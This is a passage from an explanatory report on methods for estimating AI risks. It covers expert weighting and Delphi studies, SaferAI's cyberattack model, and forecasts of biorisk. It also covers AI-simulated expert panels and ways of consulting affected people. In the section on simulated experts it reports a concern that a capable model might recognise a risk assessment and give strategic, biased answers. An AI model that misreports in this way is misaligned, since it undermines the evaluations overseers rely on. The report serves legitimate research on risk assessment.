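where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

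The information score I rewards precision, because an expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. It is the average, over the questions, of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of interval i in a distribution spread evenly over all the plausible values. The expert's weight is then

w = C × I if C is at least a cut-off α, and w = 0 otherwise.

The analysts divide each expert's weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1, then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

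Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than precision does. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions, and the truth falls below their 5% to 95% range twice and above it twice. On the other 16 questions, it falls above their middle value as often as below it. That expert's C is about 0.62. A second expert with eight misses, four on each side, has a C of about 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about a hundred times the weight of the second.

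The weights can only be as good as the test used to set them. A virologist who predicts laboratory failures well may have no idea how many people want to start an epidemic, and there are few known answers to test that with. Weighting also doesn't always change the estimate much. In a 2019 study, 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz's comparison shows that the weighted and unweighted results for 2050 under strong warming were close.

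### From single judgements to total risk

A scenario can contain dozens of uncertain quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a way to combine them, developed at the non-profit SaferAI and tested mainly on cyberattacks. Each scenario is defined by its attacker, target and type of attack. The lists for cybersecurity give 560 combinations, so the researchers choose a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks or show how AI could help. They then multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. This is the same calculation as the N × P × h formula for biological attacks, except that the formula uses a single number for attempts.

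In a simple ransomware scenario with made-up figures, ten criminal groups each make five attempts a year. They can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 10% of the time. If they try both and the two are independent, their chance of getting in is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. Once in, they must lock the company's files, which works half the time, so 14% of attempts succeed. Fifty attempts produce seven successes on average, and at $500,000 each the expected damage is $3.5 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of tricking an employee to 40%, the share of attempts that succeed rises to 23% and the expected damage to $5.75 million a year.

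The SaferAI team first estimates the baseline from incident reports and past cases, then asks a specialist to review it. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, the team sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person.

To estimate the effect of AI, the modellers ask experts a conditional question based on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI models. If a given task is the hardest that a model can reliably do, how likely is a criminal group with that model to complete this step? They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A developer could then test a new model, find the hardest task it can reliably do and look up the corresponding estimate without consulting the experts again. The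 experts answer in the IDEA format, and people with strong forecasting records question their reasoning during the discussion.

The modellers fit a probability distribution to each expert's range. They use the Beta distribution for probabilities because its values stay between 0 and 1. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value for every quantity from that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly damage. If 900 of 10,000 runs exceed $10 million, the modellers can report a 9% chance that the scenario's expected damage is above $10 million a year. They use one expert's views throughout each run because an expert who thinks criminals are highly skilled will probably rate several steps as easy.

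The result describes uncertainty about the average year. A single year could be much worse, and Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate risks dominated by rare disasters. They also leave out some connections between quantities. For example, more criminals will presumably try an attack that works more often, but the model treats the number of attackers and the success rate as independent. Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers tend to leave out connections because each one is something else to estimate. Five quantities have ten possible pairwise connections, and ten quantities have 45.

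Murray and colleagues would also like a total for all scenarios, which a company could compare with its threshold. They haven't produced one, because each scenario needed so much detail that they could model only a few. The sum of those few would probably be too low. Even a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert. For a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi study with human experts for just one scenario and experimented with AI models as estimators to cover more scenarios.

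The SaferAI team hopes to extend the method to biological weapons but does not claim that it works for bias. Developers of a hiring tool need it less, because they can count the women and men the tool shortlists.

### Three experts, four answers

After questioning the experts, modellers need a rule for combining their answers. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic at 0.1%, 0.3% and 3%. The table shows the combined estimate under four common rules, and how each result changes if the highest or lowest estimate becomes more extreme. The weighted mean uses weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which might have come from a test like Cooke's.

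| Rule | 0.1%, 0.3% and 3% | If the highest were 30% | If the lowest were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.13% | 10.13% | 1.10% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.45% | 0.97% | 0.04% |
| Weighted mean | 0.53% | 3.23% | 0.51% |

The highest estimate supplies nearly nine-tenths of the mean, so the mean mostly reflects one person's view. The median, or middle value, stays at 0.3% whether the third expert says 3% or 30%. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together. It reduces the effect of a high outlier, but a very low estimate can pull the result down, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. In the weighted mean, the third expert has only a tenth of the weight but still contributes more than half of the total.

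A company that had set its threshold at 1% a year would have to act if it used the mean, but could carry on under the other three rules. It should therefore choose the rule before it sees the estimates.

The best choice depends on why the third expert disagrees. An intelligence analyst might know of a group that the other two have never heard of, in which case the median discards the panel's most important information. But the third expert might have misread the question and given the risk for a decade instead of a year. A 3% risk over ten years is about 0.3% a year, which would match the second expert's estimate. No formula can distinguish these cases, so the modellers need to ask the experts for their reasons before combining the estimates. If they can't resolve the disagreement and have no grounds for trusting one expert more than another, the mean is the most defensible single figure,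 because it treats each expert as equally likely to be right. They should publish the separate estimates with it.

Murray and colleagues pick experts at random with equal chances when they run their model, which in effect takes the mean of the experts' estimates. The average over all runs is sensitive to the most worried expert, but the spread of the runs shows how far the experts disagree.

### Forecasts of epidemic risk

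The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked experts for numbers like these. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The researchers asked them how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

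The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The researchers then asked the experts for estimates assuming various levels of AI ability. If an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. In the same scenario, it fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

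Such figures are hard to check, because a year without an epidemic fits a risk of 0.3% about as well as a risk of 1.5%. But the participants also predicted when AI would reach each level, and those predictions could soon be checked. The median participant expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

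More than half of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Expertise in these fields doesn't equip someone to predict how fast AI will improve, so their inaccurate forecasts don't mean they were poor judges of biology. But a company that had relied on the dates they forecast would have planned its safeguards about five years too late.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

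The institute's next study tested knowledge closer to the experts' own work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many of the 153 novices in Hong and colleagues' trial would complete all three main tasks. The researchers collected the forecasts while the trial was running.

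| Group | Median forecast without chatbots | Median forecast with chatbots | Errors in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 1 and 11 |
| Biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% | Between the other two groups' |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 23 and 35 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 5 and 22 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

Every group's median forecast was too high for novices both with and without a chatbot. The virologists, who knew the subject best, were furthest off, mainly because they thought 30% of novices would succeed with only the internet. Their median forecasts implied that a chatbot would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' implied that it would double.

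The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain because the groups were small. None of the researchers' comparisons between them was statistically significant. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time. The trial was noisy too, since only nine people finished all three tasks. Chance could explain an error of a few percentage points, but it could hardly explain errors as large as the virologists'.

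Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop had doubted that generalist forecasters could handle such technical questions. In this case the forecasters did better than the specialists, though Parry and colleagues caution against drawing a firm conclusion from one result. Virologists are still needed to say which steps a scenario should contain and what counts as success. The SaferAI arrangement, in which forecasters question specialists about their reasons, makes better use of both groups than relying on forecasters alone.

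The two studies also show errors in opposite directions. Experts expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written virology test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. A company therefore can't correct for expert error by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

In the later study, participants put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though AI had by then reached the level that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two studies used different panels, and the later one defined a major outbreak slightly more broadly, including outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the comparison suggests that people's answers to "what if AI could do this?" may be a poor guide to what they will believe once it can.

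Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, a quarter of the participants had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter had put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

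Parry and colleagues also ran a test similar to Cooke's. They scored the participants on 12 questions whose answers were by then known and selected the best 15, a group of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. This group's median for the outbreak risk had been 0.18% in the first survey, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. The gap is small relative to the disagreement among individuals, so the people who forecast the trial well did not have a radically different view of the danger. The lower figure is consistent with earlier evidence. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, found that specialists in biological risk generally predicted higher chances of catastrophe than superforecasters did.

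### The 272-expert Delphi study

For their Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues recruited people through a database of experts, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The team could track responses for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part.

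The panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America and 68% were men. The panel answered in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 members completed all three. After each round, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons given for them. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of the severity scale, which let them show how uncertain they were. They did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and once for a future with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

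Assuming nothing changed, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimates were highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), followed by concentration of power (18.0%) and competition between developers (16.6%). Assuming practical efforts were made, only five risks remained above 10%, but none fell below 5%. The panel thought users and other affected people were the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility to act.

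The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is equivalent to about 4.6% a year, 15 times the biology experts' baseline for an epidemic, but the two numbers measure different things. Saeri and colleagues' category also covers cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. They also report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%.

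The choice of panel may also have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant rated only the risks in their own field, which they may take especially seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their experts were AI specialists with no proven record as forecasters. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks. The survey described the second future so loosely that participants may have imagined quite different policies.

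Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, and a company should use them that way. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, but it also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns.

### AI-simulated experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have used AI models in their place. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst, and had it answer separately in each. A model also acted as facilitator, summarising the answers and sending them back for another round. Such a panel costs little, and the researchers can run it again whenever the evidence changes. When they gave a panel newer measurements of the ice sheets, for example, its median estimates of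 sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

They first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models from 2025, were off by about five or six percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. But the panels were overconfident. Depending on the benchmark, the true score fell within the ranges they gave as plausible only 39% to 80% of the time.

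Lorenz and Fritz then compared the simulated panels with human ones. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had asked two groups of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI models of different ability. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one group by only 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

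The results were worse on unfamiliar questions. For 2050 under strong warming, human experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 120 millimetres, while both AI panels estimated about 65. For 2300, the two AI panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Threat modelling mostly requires estimates of things that have never happened, and these panels are least dependable on such questions.

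Five simulated experts are also much less varied than five people. In the ransomware study, when one model played different roles, its first answers were 2.4 percentage points apart, and a round of feedback cut the gap to 0.5. When different models played the same role, their answers stayed more than four points apart. Modellers who want a second opinion should therefore use another company's model instead of giving the same model another role.

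A more basic objection is that the method is circular, because it relies on AI to judge how dangerous AI is. If models tend to underestimate what models can do, the mistake will affect every estimate they make. Jackson and colleagues add that a more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and give biased or even strategic answers. Researchers may find this hard to detect, since there have been no AI-enabled catastrophes to compare the answers with.

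The usual defence of simulated experts is that human experts are too few to supply the hundreds of estimates a full risk model may need. Without simulated experts, modellers might have to fill most of the gaps with their own guesses. Jackson and colleagues accept this as a reason not to rule the method out, but they want researchers to validate it and combine it with human oversight.

The scarcity of experts is a good reason to use AI estimates for the many quantities that barely affect the result, but a weak one for the few that decide whether a company releases a model, because the company can afford human experts for those. Where the company does use AI estimates, it could reduce the circularity by using models from other developers and testing them on new results such as the laboratory trial. Checking that the models agree with human experts is not enough, since an AI panel that imitated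 the virologists perfectly would have repeated their mistaken prediction that 40% of the novices with chatbots would succeed.

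## Consulting the people who may be harmed

Modellers choose experts for their training or forecasting record. People whom an AI system may harm usually have neither. The arguments for consulting them are instead that they may notice things experts miss and that they are entitled to a say. Both arguments have weaknesses, which affect whom modellers should ask and how.

### Noticing what others miss

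The argument about noticing comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers began to develop in the 1970s. The theory holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society. People who live with a danger have to learn how it works to avoid it, while people who are safe from it can remain ignorant. Those who write threat models are often safe from the harms they describe, so a model written without the people in danger will probably leave some of the danger out. *Participatory Threat Modelling* (Slupska, Dawson Duckworth et al., 2021) applies this reasoning to computer security. Security experts present their threat models as impartial but rely on their own experience and their assumptions about ordinary users, so most models of smart homes omit abusive partners.

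Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) helps explain why modellers may not learn what people in danger know, even when those people speak up. In what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, prejudice makes listeners believe someone less. In hermeneutical injustice, society has no concept for what happened to the victims, so they struggle to explain it even to themselves. One of Fricker's examples is sexual harassment, which women suffered long before anyone coined the term in the 1970s. A woman rejected 50 times by software may be in a similar position if she can tell something is wrong but has no name for it and nobody to complain to.

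The main objection is that people can be in danger without noticing. Usman and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers who study threats to people, and one described participants who routinely used smart TVs without realising that the sets were online and could collect their data. Rejected applicants, too, often don't know that software was involved. Many standpoint theorists reply that people achieve a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them, and don't get one automatically by belonging to a group. That makes the argument more modest, but it also implies that modellers should explain how a system works before asking what could go wrong, and that they may learn more from applicants who have compared experiences than from the same applicants interviewed separately.

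### Having a say

The argument about entitlement uses the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Choices within a threat model can greatly affect people's interests. If modellers class a lost interview as negligible, or accept a 1% yearly risk of an epidemic, other people bear the consequences, so the principle implies that those people should have a say.

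In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who takes part and which options they consider, so nobody can list the affected people first and then consult them. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everybody in the world a say in almost everything. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot faces this problem because its product could harm people in any country.

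Being affected by a decision may not be enough to entitle someone to a say in it. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman choosing a husband from four suitors. Her choice deeply affects all four men, but none of them is entitled to a vote. Rejected job applicants differ from the suitors because an employer owes applicants fair consideration, so they have a claim to a say in what counts as fair, even though none of them has a right to the job.

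Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would limit the principle by giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it (*Democracy and Proportionality*, 2010). Someone who depends on finding work in a town where every employer uses the same software has a far larger stake in that software than an occasional applicant elsewhere. In a deliberate epidemic, people's stakes are more nearly equal, so a random sample of the public or an elected government has a better claim to decide than any particular group. This doesn't fully answer Goodin, because somebody still has to judge the stakes before anyone is consulted. But modellers can publish a rough judgement and let people who think they have been left out object.

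### Workshops on people's own threats

Participatory threat modelling is the method closest to the standpoint argument. Slupska and colleagues held eight workshops with about 90 people. Four workshops were in person in the UK, and the rest were online because of the pandemic. They recruited through noticeboards, social media and newsletters, and for some workshops through groups such as Victims of Image Crime. Participants needed no technical knowledge. The organisers asked participants what they wanted to protect online, what made them feel threatened and what they wanted to improve. They then helped participants change their settings and tools, and finished with a general discussion.

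People could type answers anonymously on their own devices, and these appeared on a shared screen where others could comment. The researchers collected 419 of these responses, recorded four focus groups and later interviewed seven people. Some participants named standard threats such as stolen passwords, but many worried more about their reputations and relationships. One feared public shaming more than theft. A trans participant lived in a country that did not let people change their names to match their gender. The participant's online bank used their legal name, so every payment could reveal that they were trans.

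A modeller could turn that account into a scenario with almost no changes. The source of danger is a bank that displays legal names, the next step is a payment that someone else sees, and the harm is exposure to whatever that person does with the information. No attacker needs to break into anything. A similar workshop for the hiring tool might invite women who have returned to work after raising children, show them how the ranking works and ask how it could go wrong for them.

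The wording of questions affects what people report. One researcher whom Usman and colleagues interviewed had asked participants what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer, although they had just spent half an hour describing how they protected it. Questions about bad experiences or uncomfortable situations work better. More specific prompts can remind people of threats they would otherwise forget, but may also suggest concerns they did not have. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), a study that used the method with young Chinese women living alone, acknowledges this priming effect. Modellers can reduce it by starting with open questions and recording which threats people raised before any prompt.

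The eight workshops included no comparison with an expert-written threat model for the same purpose, so they can't show how much the method adds. No product team was waiting to use the results either. Shostack notes that some outside critics of threat modelling have lacked access to developers or knowledge of how people build software. An engineer attending a workshop could say which threats the company could fix, though participants might then speak less freely about the company.

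### Turning a survey into a test

In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) used a survey of an affected group to build an automated test. They recruited 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults through university mailing lists, online communities and social media, and asked which stereotypes about their gender or sexuality had harmed them. The researchers sorted the answers by identity, extracted 182 statements, and combined these with sentence templates, names and identity terms to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence calls LGBTQ people sinful and the second says the same of heterosexual people.

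The test measures how often a language model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ+ people than to its counterpart. An unbiased model would score 50. The 20 models tested, all small by today's standards, averaged 66.5 and ranged from 55.9 to 79.8. The average score also varied by group, from 60.0 for statements about queer people to 75.9 for those about asexual people, and testing only for bias against LGBTQ+ people in general would not have shown these differences.

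Felkner and colleagues then gave 16 of the models further training on text about LGBTQ+ issues. Training on news articles lowered the average score from 66.5 to 57.2, and training on tweets, many by members of the community, lowered it to 49.5. They take this as evidence that the community's own words are more useful than what others write about it. But tweets also differ from news articles in style and length, which could explain some of the gap. Individual scores after training on tweets ranged from 36.7 to 70.3, so not every model was even-handed, even though the average was near 50.

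A test like this can show whether a model has absorbed a stereotype that people report as harmful, but not how often the stereotype affects a decision, so it supplies evidence for only one step of a scenario. For the hiring tool, modellers could ask women which assumptions recruiters had made about them, then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the detail that triggers each assumption. A low score would be only limited reassurance, because the survey might have missed people who knew of other stereotypes. Felkner and colleagues, for example, surveyed mostly Americans and too few older, Black, Hispanic and Native American people.

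### Community testing in nine countries

People can also test a model directly. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four language models in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The models were Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, as GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports.

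IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* describes workshops before the event at which organisers and testers agreed on the three main bias concerns for each country. IMDA also recommends consulting local people on how bad an answer must be to count as harmful. A modeller could use the agreed concerns as a list of harms and the local judgements to set a threshold. The successful attacks would show which scenarios are possible.

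IMDA describes the testers at the in-person event as experts in culture, languages and AI, rather than simply members of the groups that the bias might harm. The six from Japan came from universities, AI institutes and an industry association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Such experts can recognise a stereotype in their own language that an American engineer would miss, but they may know much less about life as a migrant worker or a member of a poor rural minority in their own country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second round, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, which tested for leaks of private data instead of bias. Ordinary users have an obvious stake in preventing such leaks, but finding them takes more technical skill than recognising an insult.

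### Surveys and citizens' juries

Surveys reach more people but give each of them less time. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 Americans, recruiting equal numbers from ten groups defined by ethnicity and age. Each participant thought of tasks for an AI system like today's chatbots, and for a far more capable one five to ten years later. They then chose one task and described how failure or misuse could cause harm, who would suffer most, and what would happen if nobody developed AI for that task. Finally, they decided whether anyone should develop it.

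The participants raised harms that add to experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in institutions. Their views on what would happen without a use predicted their final decisions better than their views on what would happen with it. Modellers who ask only about a system's dangers would miss what people think would happen without it. For the biology chatbot, modellers should also ask students and patients what they would lose if it refused more questions.

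Modellers can use a citizens' jury to find out what people think after learning more about a subject, which is hard to learn from a survey. Jurors hear evidence and question experts before they vote. In *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues describe two British juries of 18 people who each met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy in two medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. By these jurors' standards, an employer who assumed that applicants want only the most accurate ranking would have the wrong priorities. Because only 36 people took part, the juries are better evidence of which reasons persuade people than of what share of the public agrees.

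### How much groups differ

If everyone gave the same answers, modellers could ask whoever was easiest to reach. Researchers test whether people agree by having many of them rate the same AI outputs. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they discarded 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most datasets.

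A safety expert's label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert saw a danger and the majority did not, and in 4% the reverse was true. As a group, these raters therefore caught few harms that the expert had missed. But the researchers chose them for demographic balance, not because they had suffered the harms in question, and a majority vote can hide a large minority. If 45 of the 104 raters thought a conversation unsafe, the majority label would still be "safe".

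Later studies have measured the differences between groups more precisely. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ratings on a five-point scale, so they presumably describe odds rather than points. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

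Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate 150 chatbot requests, most of them borderline, from 0 (harmless) to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in the ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3%. Experience of abuse online was one of the two strongest predictors of a higher rating, while race and income did not predict ratings on their own. This fits the reply that a standpoint depends on people's experiences and not simply on their group.

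The newest comparison across cultures, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), found only eight safety datasets among 1,062 candidate records that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. On average, demographics explained about 5% of the differences in how strict raters were overall. Knowing a rater's cultural region improved the predictions further in six of the eight datasets.

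These averages are small, but they can hide items that matter a great deal to one group. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their answers to a global survey of values, then looked for items that only one group would consider unsafe. They gave each item a score for each group,

S = H × (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × …,

where H is the probability that most people in that group would call the item unsafe, and H₁, H₂ and so on are the same probabilities for the other groups. One comment attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of eight raters from secular countries with a strong emphasis on self-expression found it harmful, but all five from more traditional countries did. On those votes alone, S is about 0.98 for the traditional group.

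With a cut-off of 0.5, roughly 10% of the items in most of the datasets were unsafe to only one group, and developers who left that group out would have labelled them safe. With a cut-off of 0.7, the figure fell to about 3%. The choice of cut-off matters because some groups had as few as three raters per item. If all three raters in one group object to an item and one of three in another does, S is 0.64, which is between the two cut-offs. A few more raters could therefore reverse the result for some of the items in the 10%.

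Some questions may divide groups much less. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that 550 raters, mostly British and American, had similar preferences across demographic groups when they chose between actions in various situations. Experts can also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the strictest and most lenient of three mental-health experts differed by about 1.25 standard deviations.

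Together, these studies suggest that modellers shouldn't rely on demographic quotas alone. Individuals vary so much that a panel with one woman and one man reveals little about women and men in general. Modellers should instead recruit several people with relevant experience, such as long-term unemployment, and keep each person's answers separate. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on everyone's ratings reduced toxic output by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that majority votes can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

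AI models are not yet a dependable substitute for missing human ratings. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models. On the dataset with all four cultural groups, the models did not consistently predict the groups' judgements better than a program that always answered "unsafe". They did better at identifying items on which the groups were likely to disagree, which could help modellers decide which items to pay human raters to judge.

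### Bias bounties and token participation

People who agree to take part may have no influence. Critics have said this of bias bounties in particular. In a bias bounty, a company pays outsiders who find discriminatory behaviour in its system, much as software firms pay for reports of security flaws. Twitter held one in 2021 for its automatic photo-cropping software. Bogdan Kulynych won $3,500 for showing that the software favoured slim, young, light-skinned faces.

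*Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop held by Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ+ researchers, at which participants criticised and redesigned bounty schemes. Participants questioned who owns a bounty, what it rewards and whether it works, and much of what they wanted to say did not fit the format. The organisers recommended that communities should own bounties, and that companies should also involve those communities in designing systems.

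The criticism is strongest when the dispute is over the system's purpose. A company that runs a bounty chooses which system to open, what counts as bias and which findings to act on. An applicant could win a prize for showing that a hiring tool marks down women who have taken a career break, but not for arguing that software should not rank applicants at all. Welfare clients in Amsterdam raised a similar objection to a system for checking benefit claims. Companies can fairly reply that a bounty gives them specific faults to fix, as Twitter's did. A bounty is therefore a reasonable way to look for known types of harm, but a poor substitute for asking people what should count as harm.

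Other methods can be tokenistic too. Slupska and colleagues admit their own study was not fully participatory, because participants had no part in designing it. A simple check is whether organisers can name a scenario, severity level or threshold that changed because of what people said. If nothing changed, they should be able to tell participants why. Good advice sometimes confirms what modellers already thought, so an unchanged threat model doesn't prove the consultation was tokenistic.

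### Unpaid work and distress

Consultation takes time, often from people who have little to spare. The volunteers who built AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms met at least every two weeks, which would be hard for someone with two jobs and no childcare. Leaving this work unpaid is unfair to those who do it and also affects who can take part. Slupska (2021) warns in *Security Through Care* that digital self-defence guides can create extra "safety work" for survivors of abuse who are already overburdened. A consultation that produces advice for victims but no change to the product has the same effect.

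Paying people is the obvious remedy, though the payments can be small. Mun and colleagues paid $9.67 an hour for a survey that typically took 25 minutes, or about $4 a person. Payment can attract impostors. Researchers told Usman and colleagues that online recruitment often drew bots and scam accounts, and that asking people to prove their identity on camera felt intrusive. Recruiting through a trusted local organisation avoids some of these problems, and modellers should pay that organisation for its time too.

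Questions about harm can cause distress. Felkner and colleagues asked people to recall stereotypes that had hurt them, so they warned participants beforehand and let them skip any question or stop. Slupska and colleagues scheduled breaks in workshops on sensitive subjects and named an organiser whom distressed participants could approach. Taking part can also be dangerous, for example if an abusive partner finds the invitation. *SoK* (2023), a guide to digital-safety research with people at risk, recommends making a threat model of the research itself, including who might want to find out what participants said.

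Researchers may also discover a threat that a participant has not noticed and can do nothing about. Telling the participant may only frighten them, but keeping quiet treats them as only a source of data. Modellers can avoid some of these problems by first reading existing complaints, court cases and research. They can then ask participants only about what nobody has recorded, and warn them in advance that they may learn of new risks.

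### Spokespeople and people who cannot be asked

Researchers often find it easier to talk to a charity or a community leader than to the people they represent. Some researchers in Usman and colleagues' study had interviewed case managers instead of migrants, or parents and teachers instead of children. This can protect people at risk, and a case manager who has met 200 migrants may see patterns that no single migrant could. But the case manager has an employer, a professional outlook and perhaps an interest in more funding. Organisations that help with recruitment may also expect something in return, and one researcher felt pressure to produce the results a partner wanted.

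Because agreement within groups is low, it is risky to treat any spokesperson's opinion as the group's. Relying on a spokesperson's factual reports is less risky because modellers can check them, for example when an adviser says that clients with career breaks keep getting rejected within minutes. But if the adviser says that applicants would accept automated ranking in exchange for faster answers, modellers need to ask applicants, including some who have no contact with the organisation.

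Some of the people who may be harmed are still children, and others have not been born and cannot be consulted. A hiring tool in use for 20 years will reject people who are now in primary school, and an engineered disease could affect generations to come. One option is to appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. Another is role-play. In an exercise in the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents planned as if they were living in 2060, and they gave more priority to difficult, long-term projects than residents who planned from the present (Hara et al., 2019).

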